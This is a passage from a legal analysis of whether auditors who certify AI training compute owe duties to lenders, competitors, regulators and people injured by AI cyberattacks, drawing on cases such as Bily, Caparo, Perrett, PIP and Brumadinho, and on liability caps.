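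### Three American tests

American courts have since disagreed about how close a third party must be to the auditor before it can sue for negligence.

New York has stayed closest to *Ultramares*. In *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985), its highest court required *near-privity*, a relationship almost as close as a contract. The auditor must have known that its report was for a particular purpose and that a known party intended to rely on it for that purpose. The auditor must also have done something that linked it to that party and showed that it understood the reliance. Under this test, the court rejected a claim by a lender that had received the accounts without dealing directly with the auditors, although the lender alleged that they should have known it would rely on the accounts. The court allowed a claim by a client's main lender to continue, where the auditors had met and communicated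 with the lender repeatedly.

In *Security Pacific v. Peat Marwick* (1992), the same court held that a lender cannot create the link just by making an unsolicited call to the auditor. Lucas saw little reason to require a link at all, since an auditor who knows which lender will use its report, and for which loan, already knows what risk it is taking.

According to Feinman's *Liability of Accountants for Negligent Auditing* (2003), most states have taken a middle course by following section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. The Restatement is the American Law Institute's summary of American law, and it binds no court until that court adopts it. Under section 552, people who carelessly supply false information to guide others in business are liable only to a limited group whom they intend to guide, or whom they know their client intends to guide. The claimant must also have relied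 on the information in the transaction that the supplier or the client had in mind, or in a substantially similar one.

In one of the Restatement's examples, a client tells its auditor that it needs the audit to get a $50,000 bank loan. The auditor may be liable to whichever bank makes the loan, even if the client had named a different one. But if the auditor agreed to the work on the express understanding that only one named bank would see the report, other banks cannot sue. In a third example, an auditor who performs an ordinary yearly audit, knowing only that lenders often read such reports, owes those lenders no duty. A compute auditor's liability to a lender could therefore depend on a single email in which the developer mentioned the loan.

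William Prosser, who oversaw the drafting of the standard, admitted he was not entirely satisfied with its wording. Feinman calls the standard diffuse. Some courts that apply it come close to requiring near-privity, while others let almost any foreseeable claimant sue.

New Jersey's Supreme Court went furthest in *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983). The claimants had sold their business in exchange for shares in Giant Stores, a retailer whose audited accounts were false. The court held that an auditor owes a duty to everyone it should reasonably foresee will receive the accounts from the client for a proper business purpose and rely on them for that purpose. It expected auditors to take more care and buy insurance, and their clients to bear much of the cost. The rule still excluded people who got the accounts from someone other than the client, such as a stockbroker. Lucas objected that the court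 gave no principled reason for this limit, because an auditor can foresee those readers just as easily.

Few other states have adopted this foreseeability test. Wisconsin's highest court adopted it in 1983, and Mississippi's endorsed it in 1987 in a case it decided on other grounds. In 1995 New Jersey's legislature replaced the *Rosenblum* rule with a statute close to New York's test. Under the statute, the client must generally have identified the claimant to the accountant, and the accountant must have shown the claimant that it understood the claimant intended to rely on its work.

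Illinois, the only state with an AI audit requirement, is one of four states that Lucas lists as having enacted privity or near-privity rules for accountants by 1992. The Illinois statute makes an exception for fraud, and also lets a third party sue if the accountant knew that a primary aim of the client was to benefit or influence that party. But it protects only licensed accountants and their firms. An engineering firm that audited compute would come under the state's general law, which allows some negligence claims against businesses that supply information to guide others. It could therefore face different liability from an accounting firm that made the same mistake about the same training run.

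### The argument in Bily v. Arthur Young

*Bily* concerned Osborne Computer Corporation, which made the first mass-market portable personal computer. Its auditor, Arthur Young, approved accounts for 1982 that showed a profit of $69,000. An expert for the investors who later sued put the true result at a loss of more than $3 million. An Arthur Young partner personally delivered 100 copies of the audit opinion to the company. Investors put money into the company in early 1983, hoping to profit from a planned share offering, but it was bankrupt by September. A jury rejected the investors' claims of fraud and negligent misrepresentation, but found Arthur Young negligent and awarded them about $4.3 million.

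The California Supreme Court reversed the award by five votes to two. Chief Justice Lucas held that only the client can sue for negligence in the audit itself. Third parties can sue for negligent misrepresentation (making a false statement without reasonable grounds for believing it), but only if they meet a test based on section 552. They must also show that they actually and justifiably relied on the auditor's report.

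He argued that a wider duty would make auditors pay far more than their fault deserved. The client writes the accounts, supplies the auditor's information and decides who sees the report. By the time anybody sues, the client is often bankrupt, and the auditor is the only defendant left with money. An audit opinion also depends on many judgments, unlike the weight of a load of beans, which anyone can check. Few audits would look perfect in hindsight.

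Lucas also thought that lenders and investors could protect themselves by investigating the company, hiring their own auditor, demanding security or better terms, or asking the company's auditor to report to them directly. If they could sue instead, he reasoned, the auditor would become an insurer of bad loans. He doubted that a wider duty would improve audits much, and suspected that it would make them more expensive and harder to get, especially in young industries where many companies fail.

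Kennard replied that companies buy audits mostly to persuade outsiders, so auditors should expect outsiders to rely on them. The client wants a favourable opinion more than a careful one, and an auditor who misses the client's own errors has not harmed the client. If outsiders cannot sue either, the auditor may face no claim at all. She thought section 552 "penalizes knowledge and rewards ignorance", because an auditor can avoid liability by arranging not to learn who will read its report. Separate audits for each lender would waste money, and small investors could not afford them. If liability became too heavy, a legislature could cap it.

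Neither side had much evidence. Kennard admitted this, but suggested that legislatures in states such as New Jersey would have abolished the foreseeability rule if it had done serious harm. New Jersey's legislature did abolish it three years later, which weakens her argument, although lobbying by accountants could explain the repeal just as well as real harm. Feinman surveyed the empirical research in 2003 and found that it did not resolve the dispute. He cites *Bily* as an example of increasingly conservative courts resisting the growth of auditors' liability. If he is right, the decision may partly reflect the judges' general outlook as well as anything particular to auditing.

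Lucas's argument about judgment is weaker for a compute certificate, because a count of operations is closer to the weight of a load of beans than to an opinion on a company's finances. His point about self-protection is stronger, because lenders to a developer of this size are unlikely to be naive. But if each lender commissioned its own audit, every extra auditor would see logs that reveal how the developer trains its models. One careful audit that several named lenders could rely on would be cheaper and safer than five separate ones.

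### Caparo and the purpose of an audit

English courts pay particular attention to the audit's purpose. The leading case is *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court.

Fidelity, a listed manufacturer of electrical equipment, announced disappointing profits in May 1984. Its shares fell from 143p in March to 63p by early June. Caparo began buying them, held 29.9% of the company by 6 July, and completed a takeover that autumn after offering up to 125p a share. It then claimed that Fidelity's reported profit of £1.3 million should have been a loss of more than £400,000, and that the auditors, Touche Ross, had been negligent in approving the accounts.

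The courts had to decide only whether the auditors would have owed Caparo a duty if its allegations were true. The trial judge said they would not. A majority of the Court of Appeal thought the auditors owed a duty to Caparo as an existing shareholder, though not as an outside investor. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty in either capacity. Parliament had required the audit so that shareholders could use their rights as a body at the general meeting, but Caparo had used the accounts to decide whether to buy shares.

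Lord Bridge, who gave one of the main opinions, compared the claim with earlier cases in which courts had recognised a duty. In one of them, a surveyor valued a house for a mortgage lender, knowing that the buyer would probably rely on the valuation. In all of these cases, the defendant knew what transaction the claimant was considering, that the information would reach the claimant, and that the claimant would very likely rely on it. A statement in general circulation is different, because strangers may use it for purposes that its maker has no particular reason to expect. Lord Bridge saw no reason to give those strangers the benefit of the auditor's expertise for any purpose they chose.

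A lender that used a compute report to price a loan would face the same objection if the auditor had certified the report to help a regulator decide whether a developer was above the threshold. The lender would be using the certificate for a purpose it wasn't intended for.

In *Caparo*, Lord Bridge said that the law should develop by analogy with established cases. He also mentioned three requirements for a duty: the harm was foreseeable, the parties were in a relationship of "proximity", and a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. But he described proximity and fairness as little more than convenient labels. Lawyers have often treated the three requirements as a general test, a reading the UK Supreme Court has since rejected, notably in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018) and *N v Poole Borough Council* (2019). A lender suing over a compute certificate in London would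 therefore do better to look for similar cases about careless statements than to argue that a duty would be fair.

*Royal Bank of Scotland v Bannerman Johnstone Maclay* (2002) is probably the most helpful case for a lender. The bank's lending terms required a company to send it audited accounts, and the bank alleged that the auditors had learned of this during their work. A Scottish judge refused to dismiss the bank's claim, noting that the auditors could have disclaimed responsibility, and an appeal court agreed in 2005. British auditors now routinely include disclaimers in their reports. A compute auditor that came across the developer's loan agreement could face a similar claim if it did not disclaim responsibility to the lender.

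Australian law is less favourable to third parties. In *Esanda v Peat Marwick Hungerfords* (1997), the High Court of Australia rejected a claim by a finance company that said it had relied on a corporate group's audited accounts, because the company had alleged little more than that the auditors should have foreseen its reliance. In the same year, in *Hercules Managements v. Ernst & Young*, the Supreme Court of Canada refused to let shareholders recover their investment losses from auditors. It accepted that the auditors could foresee the shareholders' reliance, but held that the audits were meant to help shareholders as a group supervise management, and that a wider duty would have raised the problem of indeterminate liability.

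The purpose of an audit can also help a claimant. In *Deloitte & Touche v. Livent* (2017), managers of a Canadian theatre company had falsified its accounts, and the auditors failed to expose the fraud. After the company collapsed, its receiver sued the auditors on its behalf. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed about C$40 million in damages for the careless statutory audit, because the audit was supposed to help shareholders oversee management. It refused damages for the auditors' earlier help with fundraising documents, because that work had a different purpose.

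*Livent* suggests that a developer could also have a claim against its compute auditor. Suppose a few engineers hid the reinforcement learning from the developer's board, and the auditor had agreed to report to the board as well as to the regulator. If the developer later became insolvent, its receiver could sue the auditor and use any damages to pay creditors, including the lender. The auditor would have a much better defence if the board itself had ordered the omission, because the developer would then be suing over its own lie.

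The purpose of the work also limits which losses a claimant can recover. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2021, the claimant was the auditor's own client. Grant Thornton had negligently advised the society that it could use an accounting method that would reduce how much changes in the value of its interest rate swaps (contracts to exchange one set of interest payments for another) affected its accounts. The society relied on the advice, entered into swaps, and later had to pay to end them. Linklaters' *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* explains that the scope of a professional adviser's duty depends on the purpose of the advice, judged objectively, and that the firm was liable for the cost of ending the swaps. The court agreed unanimously that this loss fell within the auditor's duty, Conventus Law (2021) reports,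 but it halved the damages because the society had also been careless.

### The lender, the competitor and the regulator

The table applies these tests to the careless auditor. In this scenario, the developer hired the auditor to satisfy a regulator and never mentioned a loan, and the lender got its copy of the certificate from the developer.

| Claimant | Near-privity | Restatement, s. 552 | Foreseeability | *Caparo* |
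|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | Fails: no link with the auditor | Fails: the auditor knew of no loan | Probably succeeds | Fails: the certificate had another purpose |
| Competitor | Fails: did not rely on the certificate | Fails for the same reason | Fails for the same reason | Fails for the same reason |
| Regulator | Duty possible, but usually no financial loss | Probably fails: no business transaction or financial loss | Duty possible, but usually no financial loss | Duty possible, but usually no financial loss |

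The lender's position improves if the auditor knew about the loan. That could be enough under section 552 or *Caparo* if the auditor also knew that its certificate was meant to support the loan. In New York, the lender would also need direct dealings with the auditor.

Even then, the lender might recover only part of its loss. Suppose it lost $150 million on the loan. Of that, $50 million resulted from the developer's penalties and lost sales after the false report came to light, and $100 million from a rival's release of a better model. Under the reasoning in *Manchester*, the auditor would probably be responsible only for the $50 million, because its job was to check a compute figure and it gave no assurance about the developer's commercial prospects. American courts would probably reach a similar result, since a claimant must link its loss to the fact concealed by the false statement.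 Kennard accepted this requirement even though she wanted a wider duty.

The competitor never lent money, set a price or made any other decision in reliance on the certificate, so its claim would fail even under the foreseeability rule. Lucas's argument about self-protection is a poor answer to the competitor's complaint, because the competitor cannot protect itself by contract. It has a better claim against the developer if the developer used the false figure to win customers and local law allows claims for unfair competition.

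The regulator relies on the certificate for the purpose the auditor intended, but it usually loses no money beyond the cost of investigating a developer it already had a duty to supervise. American courts generally do not let public bodies recover the ordinary cost of their services unless a statute allows it.

A careless auditor could therefore issue a false certificate that misled both a bank and a government agency without being liable to either. The developer might still have a claim against the auditor if its own staff had deceived it, but in the example the developer filed the false report itself, so it has little basis for one.

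### Naming the people who may rely

The auditor's *engagement letter*, which is its contract with the developer, can change this result. It could identify the lender and the loan, state that the lender may rely on the certificate when deciding whether to lend, and require the auditor to send the lender a copy directly. These terms would satisfy section 552 and be strong evidence of a duty under *Caparo*. If the auditor also confirmed to the lender that it understood how the lender would use the certificate, the lender should meet New York's test too.

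The lender might also be able to sue under the contract. Lucas left open whether people named in an engagement letter as intended beneficiaries could claim as if they were clients. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets a third party enforce a contract that expressly gives it that right. The auditor would know how much was at stake and could charge accordingly, or ask the lender to agree to a cap on liability.

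An auditor could also use the engagement letter to weaken the lender's position, by stating that it prepared the certificate only for the regulator and accepts no responsibility to anyone else. Developers that want a cheap audit would have little reason to object. The lender would then have to demand different terms before making the loan, which is the kind of bargaining Lucas had in mind. The competitor and the regulator would still gain no protection from a letter that named only the lender.

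A statute could go further by specifying whom the auditor's work is meant to benefit. Under another part of section 552, people with a public duty to supply information are liable to anyone the duty is meant to protect, for losses in the kinds of transactions it is meant to cover. This rule might apply to an auditor required by law to certify compute. But California courts might not follow it, because Lucas adopted only the part about intended users and did not endorse the rest. A lender would also struggle to show that a law about catastrophic risk is meant to protect lenders. Legislators who want lenders to have a claim should therefore include that right in the statute.

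US securities law already contains a possible model. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 applies when a company registers shares or bonds for sale to the public. Buyers can sue an accountant, an engineer, or anyone else "whose profession gives authority to a statement", if that person agreed to be named as having certified a part of the registration documents that was false. Buyers do not have to prove negligence, but the expert escapes liability by showing that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe what it certified. The statute limits claims to people who bought the securities, and limits damages to the public offering price. As Lucas points out, the expert therefore knows roughly how much it could owe.

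Section 11 could apply to a compute certificate without any change in the law. If a developer included the certificate in its registration documents with the auditor's consent, investors could argue that section 11 covers the auditor as an engineer or a similar professional. A careless auditor would have trouble proving that it had investigated reasonably. A bank that made an ordinary loan could not sue under section 11, because it would not have bought a registered security.

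None of this would help a regulator that had lost no money. A statute for compute certificates could let the regulator recover its investigation costs and the price of a new audit, or a fixed sum without proving loss. A careless auditor would then be liable to the regulator, the one party for which it had done the work.

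## Physical injury and the duties of certifiers

Unlike the lender, the patient injured when the model attacked a hospital would be suing over physical harm. The patient had no dealings with the auditor, which would defeat most negligence claims over lost money but matters much less in claims over physical injury. The patient's harder task is to prove that the wrong number on the certificate contributed to the injury.

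### Why courts protect people more than money

One reason is that physical harm usually reaches a limited number of people. A badly built aircraft can hurt the people in it and the people underneath it, whereas a client can send false accounts to any number of lenders. One party's financial loss is also often another's gain. In the *Bily* example of the blocked bridge, shops elsewhere may gain the customers that others lose, but nobody gains when someone is physically injured. A lender can also ask for security or a higher interest rate, while a patient cannot negotiate with the developer of a model that attacks a hospital.

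The first of these reasons is weaker for AI than for aircraft. One model could attack hundreds of hospitals in the same week, so a single false certificate might lead to thousands of injury claims. A court that worried about unlimited liability to lenders could also worry about liability on this scale.

### Services that protect somebody else

In the United States, the main rule is section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. It applies to people who agree to perform a service for one person and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect another. If they do the work carelessly and somebody suffers physical harm, they are liable in any of three situations:

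- their carelessness increased the risk of the harm;
- they had taken over a duty that their client owed to the injured person;
- the harm happened because the client or the injured person relied on the service.

Courts have applied the rule to product certifiers. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a fire extinguisher exploded and injured the claimant. Underwriters' Laboratories had tested and approved the design, and a federal court in Delaware allowed a claim against it to go ahead.

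A compute auditor would say that it had only checked a number and had protected nobody. The patient could reasonably reply that the law uses that number to decide which developers must manage catastrophic risks. But the patient would still have to fit one of the three situations, and the third covers only reliance by the auditor's client or the injured person. The developer, which was the client, wrote the false report itself, so it did not rely on the auditor, and neither did the patient. The regulator did rely on the certificate, but it was not the client. If the regulator had hired the auditor, the third situation would fit easily. Legislators who want injured people to have a claim should therefore consider who hires the auditor.

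An injured person would struggle to show that the auditor took over the developer's job of making the model safe, since the auditor only agreed to check a count. An auditor could also be liable for increasing the danger, but the appeals court in *Patentas v. United States* (1982) required a material change in circumstances, so merely failing to reduce an existing danger is not enough. A certificate might meet this test if it persuaded a regulator to close an investigation, but not if it sat unread in a file.

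Section 311 of the same Restatement may better support the patient's claim. It makes people who carelessly give false information liable for physical harm to those who act on it, and to third parties whom they should expect this to endanger. In *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997), a student alleged that several school districts had praised a former employee in reference letters despite knowing of complaints about his sexual misconduct. Her school hired him, and she said he assaulted her. California's Supreme Court allowed her claim, although she had never read the letters. It limited the duty to misleading statements that create a substantial, foreseeable risk of physical injury.

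The patient's claim has the same structure, with the regulator in place of the school. But the school hired a dangerous man, whereas the regulator did nothing, so for the claim to succeed, a court would have to treat the regulator's decision not to investigate as an action taken in reliance on the certificate.

### An aircraft, a ship and a poisoned well

*Perrett v. Collins and Others* (1998), a Court of Appeal case in London, concerned a light aircraft that its owner had assembled from a kit. An inspector approved the work, and the Popular Flying Association certified the aircraft as fit to fly. The gearbox and propeller did not match, and a passenger was injured when the aircraft crashed. The inspector and the association argued that they owed the passenger no duty, relying on the restrictive approach courts had developed for financial losses.

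The court disagreed. Lord Justice Hobhouse thought it would be remarkable if the law left a gap where a certifier's carelessness had foreseeably injured somebody. The court decided only whether a duty existed, on assumed facts, so it did not find that anybody had been careless.

Three years earlier, in *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords had reached the opposite result in a case about a ship. The *Nicholas H* was carrying lead and zinc from South America in February 1986 when its hull cracked. It anchored off Puerto Rico, where a surveyor from the Japanese classification society NKK recommended permanent repairs in dry dock. (Classification societies inspect ships and certify that they meet technical standards, and owners can hardly get insurance or customers without that certification.) Dry dock would have meant unloading the cargo at great expense,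 and the owners objected. The surveyor changed his mind, and the ship sailed on 2 March after temporary repairs. The new welds cracked almost at once, and the ship sank a week later with cargo worth more than $6 million.

The cargo owners sued both the shipowners and NKK. They settled with the shipowners for about $500,000, the legal limit on the shipowners' liability for a ship of that tonnage, and pursued NKK for the remaining $5.7 million or so. The Law Lords rejected the claim by four votes to one, even though the damage to property was physical and the courts assumed that the surveyor had been careless and that the loss was foreseeable.

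Lord Steyn, who wrote for the majority, was willing to assume that the relationship was close enough for a duty, but thought that a duty would be unfair. International rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, and both sides bought insurance on that basis. A claim against NKK would have disrupted this arrangement, because the shipowners would probably have ended up paying for NKK's extra insurance. NKK was also a non-profit body that worked for safety at sea and carried out about 14,500 surveys a year. Lord Steyn feared that liability would make classification societies defensive and unwilling to inspect the most dangerous ships.

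Lord Lloyd dissented. He pointed out that nobody had produced evidence about the cost of insurance, and he saw no reason to treat a surveyor who gives careless advice better than a repairer who follows it. He also thought it "almost self-evident" that the surveyor owed a duty to the crew. Nobody had died, so the majority did not have to decide that question. In *Perrett*, Hobhouse said that *Marc Rich* was irrelevant to personal injury.

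The patient looks more like the passenger than the cargo owners. No treaty divides the risk of AI cyberattacks between patients and developers, and patients do not insure themselves as cargo owners do. Many auditors would also be commercial firms, unlike NKK. However, a compute auditor has no control over a model comparable to the control that the aircraft and ship certifiers had. The aircraft could not legally take off without its certificate, and in practice the ship would not have sailed without the surveyor's approval.

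English courts can hold a defendant liable for physical injury even if it did not physically control the danger. The British Boxing Board of Control lost its appeal over the brain damage that Michael Watson suffered in a 1991 fight, despite arguing that it was purely a regulator and did not organise fights or medical care. Insurance Times called the ruling worrying for the governing bodies of other dangerous sports. But the Board set the rules for ringside medical care, which gave it far more influence over Watson's safety than a compute auditor has over the safety of a hospital.

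A compute auditor's lawyers would probably rely on *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council* (2006). The British Geological Survey had tested water from wells in Bangladesh, but not for arsenic. A villager who drank contaminated water claimed that, because of the Survey's report, the health authorities had not taken steps that would have protected him. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the House of Lords thought the claim hopeless. The Survey's work concerned the efficiency of wells, nobody had asked it whether the water was fit to drink, and its report listed what it had tested for. *Poisoned Wells* (2005), a commentary on the earlier appeal, is more sympathetic to the claim and says the authorities reasonably took the report to mean the water was safe.

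According to a note in the archive of ODG, a mailing list for academic lawyers, the court distinguished *Perrett*. Lord Hoffmann looked for some control over the dangerous situation and responsibility for it, and the Survey had neither.

The Survey's report resembles a compute certificate in ways that hurt the patient's claim. Neither document mentions the danger that caused the injury, and in both cases the harm depends on what a public authority would otherwise have done. But the Survey's report was accurate about the substances it covered, while the compute certificate is wrong about its only subject. The auditor also knows that a regulator will use the certificate to decide which developers to supervise. A court could reasonably find a duty on those grounds, although I doubt many would unless a statute gave the certificate a formal role.

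### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants worldwide. To sell them in Europe, it needed approval under EU law from a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has put forward as competent to check certain products. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a private German certifier. TÜV audited PIP's quality system and examined its design file, but did not certify what was inside any particular implant. TÜV's approval allowed PIP to put the CE mark on the implants.

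Around 2000, PIP's managers began filling some implants with cheap industrial silicone. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, the managers did this at random, kept the purchases out of the company's records, and falsified invoices to show the expected amount of medical gel. When the French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had already received PIP implants. The company went bankrupt, so the women looked for somebody else to sue.

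Elisabeth Schmitt received her implants in Germany in 2008, had them removed in 2012, and claimed €40,000 from TÜV. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) records that TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never inspected its business records or had the implants examined.

The first German court rejected her claim in 2013. It held that TÜV had broken no obligation, that the risk of a rupture was not in itself harm, and that she had not shown that her own implants contained industrial silicone. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen describe how the appeal court went further in 2014. It held that TÜV owed patients no duty at all, because TÜV's work served to get products onto the market.

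The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) states that the involvement of a notified body, which certifies medical devices, is meant to protect the people who use them. But the Court left it to national law to decide when a careless notified body must compensate those people. National rules must treat claims based on EU law no worse than similar domestic claims and must not make them practically impossible.

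National courts then reached opposite conclusions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. As Langenbucher reports, it held that TÜV could rely on PIP's documents and did not have to verify the contents of the implants independently. French courts eventually found TÜV negligent for issuing certificates without enough care, which opened the way to compensation for thousands of women. A commercial court in Toulon ruled against TÜV in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, France's highest civil court set the reversal aside in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in 2021.

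The structure of the two legal systems partly explains the difference. A German claimant who sues in tort over a broken statutory rule must show that the rule was meant to protect people like her. French law starts from a general principle that anyone whose fault causes harm must repair it. Since 2006, French courts have also allowed outsiders to sue in tort when a breach of contract harms them. The courts also disagreed about what a careful certifier would have done. The gap narrowed in one respect in 2020, when the German court held that patients may have a tort claim against a notified body, depending on the facts, although they have no claim under its contract.

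The invoices that Schmitt wanted TÜV to check might not have exposed the fraud, since PIP had falsified some of them. A compute auditor is better placed because power bills come from an electricity company, which makes them harder for the developer to fake. Even under the German ruling, the reckless auditor would struggle to avoid liability, because it saw 50 gigawatt-hours of unexplained electricity and trusted the developer anyway. The careless auditor, which never saw the bills, would have a better chance in Germany than in France.

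### The Brumadinho dam

A certifier can also face criminal charges over deaths. On 25 January 2019, a dam holding waste from a mine owned by the company Vale collapsed near Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, and killed 270 people. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certifier separate from TÜV Rheinland, had declared the dam stable in 2018.

The case depended largely on the dam's safety factor, which is its strength divided by the load on it. A dam with a factor below 1 should fail. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a factor of 1.09 for liquefaction, in which wet waste suddenly behaves like a liquid. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. In an email from May 2018, one of the engineers warned colleagues that the dam would probably not pass and that, strictly speaking, they could not sign if it didn't. He also expected pressure from Vale. If the prosecutors'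 account is right, this was closer to knowing false certification than to carelessness.

In January 2020, state prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, five of them from TÜV SÜD, and charged both companies with environmental crimes. After a long dispute over jurisdiction, the case moved to the federal courts, which accepted new charges in January 2023. The trial court scheduled evidence hearings from February 2026 to May 2027. On that timetable, a verdict would come more than eight years after the collapse.

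Relatives of the victims and campaign groups also filed a criminal complaint in Munich, Germany, in October 2019. The municipality of Brumadinho and relatives of one victim sued TÜV SÜD there for damages, and the court held a hearing in September 2021. The claimants relied on Brazilian environmental law, which can impose liability without proof of fault. TÜV SÜD denied responsibility and said that Vale, as the operator, was responsible for the dam.

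A refusal to sign might have led to an evacuation. Two weeks after the collapse, another firm refused to certify a different Vale dam in the same state, and the authorities evacuated several hundred people living below it.

### From a false figure to an injury

A claimant normally has to show that the injury would probably not have happened if the defendant had taken proper care. For most certificates, the court can start by asking what would have happened if the certifier had refused to issue the certificate.

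| Certificate | What it covered | Likely effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in *Perrett* | Fitness to fly | The aircraft could not legally take off |
| Ship in *Marc Rich* | Fitness to finish the voyage | The ship would almost certainly have stayed in port |
| PIP implants | Quality system and design | PIP could not have sold the implants in the EU |
| Brumadinho dam | Stability | Emergency measures, perhaps evacuation |
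| Compute report | Number of operations | No automatic effect on the model |

The patient has to supply evidence for that last row. The patient must first show that a true figure would have triggered legal duties. This is easy in principle, because 1.30 × 10^26 is above the threshold and the developer meets the financial tests. But the patient must also show that the regulator would have learned the figure. A careful auditor would have found the missing 28 days and refused to sign. The developer might then have corrected its report, looked for a more obliging auditor, or sent no certificate at all, which no current law would have prevented.

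The patient must also show that the developer would have obeyed those duties or been forced to. A developer that hid four weeks of training seems unlikely to have complied voluntarily, so the patient would need evidence that the regulator had the staff and willingness to act, and would have acted in time. In Illinois, the audit duty does not apply until 90 days after a developer first qualifies, so an attack could come before any auditor arrived.

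Finally, the plaintiff must show that compliance with those duties would have prevented this particular injury, which is probably the hardest step to prove. The Illinois Act requires a large developer to write and follow a safety framework but lets the developer decide much of its content, so a developer could comply fully and still release a model capable of attacking a hospital. The auditor would also argue that the attacker could have used a different model.

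The patient can lose even when each of the three steps is likely. If each is 80% likely, given the ones before it, the whole chain is 51% likely and the patient narrowly succeeds. If each is 75% likely, the chain is 42% likely and the patient gets nothing. Some American courts award partial damages for a lost chance of avoiding harm, but mostly in medical cases.

The auditor could also argue that these laws are meant to prevent a different kind of harm. California's frontier AI law, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. One injured patient is well below that threshold. The argument would be less convincing if the same attack had disabled hospitals across a state, but the federal bill's immunity for licensed assessors could then block the claim.

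### How a patient could still prove it

The patient's best argument is that the auditor should not benefit from uncertainty that its own false certificate created. Nobody knows what the regulator would have found, because the certificate gave it a reason not to look.

Some courts have made causation easier to prove. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had neither the lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required. Nobody saw what happened. California's Supreme Court made the hotel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is wrongful because it increases the risk of a certain harm, and that harm follows, a court may infer that the act caused it.

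Neither case fits perfectly. The hotel had broken a safety law, whereas no law requires a compute certificate. The missing lifeguard would also have been at the pool, whereas the officials who could have intervened here would have been in a government office. A court might relax the burden of proof on one uncertain step, but would be less willing to relax it on all three.

Documents would therefore help the patient more than presumptions would. Letters might show that the regulator asked the developer whether its new model was above the threshold, and closed the file the day it received the certificate. Other records might show that the regulator made every other developer above the threshold test for cyberattacks before release, and that those tests caught the technique used against the hospital. An internal email in which the developer's staff discussed delaying the model if the regulator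 got involved would be even stronger evidence. With evidence like this, a court could find, without guessing at any step, that the false certificate probably led to the injury.

A legislature could also shorten the causal chain by barring developers from releasing a model until they had filed a valid compute certificate. An auditor's refusal to certify would then at least delay the release, much as PIP could not sell implants without TÜV's approval. The patient would still have to show that the developer would not have corrected the figure and released the same dangerous model.

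### Insurance under the EU AI Act

An injured person who wins in court can collect damages only if the defendant can pay. Watson claimed about £1 million from the boxing board, but Insurance Times reported that the board had no insurance for such claims and had gone into administrative receivership after the original verdict.

Article 31(9) of the EU AI Act requires notified bodies that assess AI systems to take out appropriate liability insurance. Langenbucher points out that the Act does not make clear whose claims the insurance must cover. She thinks it is more likely to cover claims by the developer that hired the notified body than claims by injured people.

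She starts from the fact that the Act gives victims no right to sue for damages. They have to use the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which now covers software but applies to manufacturers, not certifiers. A separate proposal on AI liability, which the European Commission withdrew in October 2025, would not have covered certifiers either. On this reading, Article 31(9) determines who pays when a certifier fails its client. If a careless assessment forced a developer to withdraw its product, the insurance could compensate the developer while an injured user received nothing.

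This reading is plausible, but others are possible. The directive in Schmitt's case also required notified bodies to have liability insurance, and the French courts still held TÜV liable to patients. Langenbucher's argument allows for a policy that covers victims' claims where national law gives them one. But a policy can restrict its cover, as PIP's own insurer did by limiting it to harm in France. In 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the EU's general ban on nationality discrimination did not help a German patient get around that limit.

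A compute auditor would not benefit from this debate in any case, because notified bodies assess high-risk AI systems, while the Act uses training compute to classify general-purpose models under separate rules. A legislature that borrowed Article 31(9)'s insurance requirement for compute audits would need to require the insurance to cover injured third parties and give those people a claim that it would cover.

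## Caps, shared liability and immunity

An auditor that loses in court may owe far more than its share of the damages. Under *joint and several liability*, each party that contributed to a loss is liable for all of it, so the claimant can collect the full amount from whichever party has money. An auditor that pays can ask the developer to contribute, but will recover little if the developer is bankrupt. Auditors have long asked legislatures for relief, which can take five forms.

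| Limit | The most the auditor pays | Does it bind third parties? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | A sum in the statute | Yes, if the statute covers their claims |
| Cap tied to the fee | A sum that rises with the fee | Yes, if the statute covers their claims |
| Proportionate liability | Its own share of the loss | Yes, if the statute covers their claims |
| Limit agreed by contract | Whatever it agreed with the client | Usually not |
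| Immunity from suit | Nothing | Yes |

A contract between an auditor and a developer does not normally take away the rights of a patient who never saw it. However, a lender that sues under the engagement letter has to accept the letter's limits along with its benefits.

### Germany before and after Wirecard

Section 323 of Germany's Commercial Code sets fixed caps on the liability of company auditors. Until 2021, according to Baker McKenzie's *Unlimited Liability for Auditors in Germany* (2020), an auditor owed at most €1 million per audit, or €4 million if the client was a listed company. The caps applied even to gross negligence, but not to intentional breaches.

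Wirecard filed for insolvency in June 2020, after admitting that €1.9 billion it claimed to hold in Asia probably did not exist. EY, Wirecard's auditor since 2009, had approved its accounts without reservation in every previous year. Wirecard's insolvency administrator later sued EY for about €1.5 billion. If the administrator could prove only gross negligence in the five audits from 2014 to 2018, the old caps would limit the award to €20 million, a little over 1% of the claim.

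The German legislature changed section 323 in a wider law on financial market integrity, known as FISG, which came into force on 1 July 2021. The caps now depend on the client and on how careless the auditor was:
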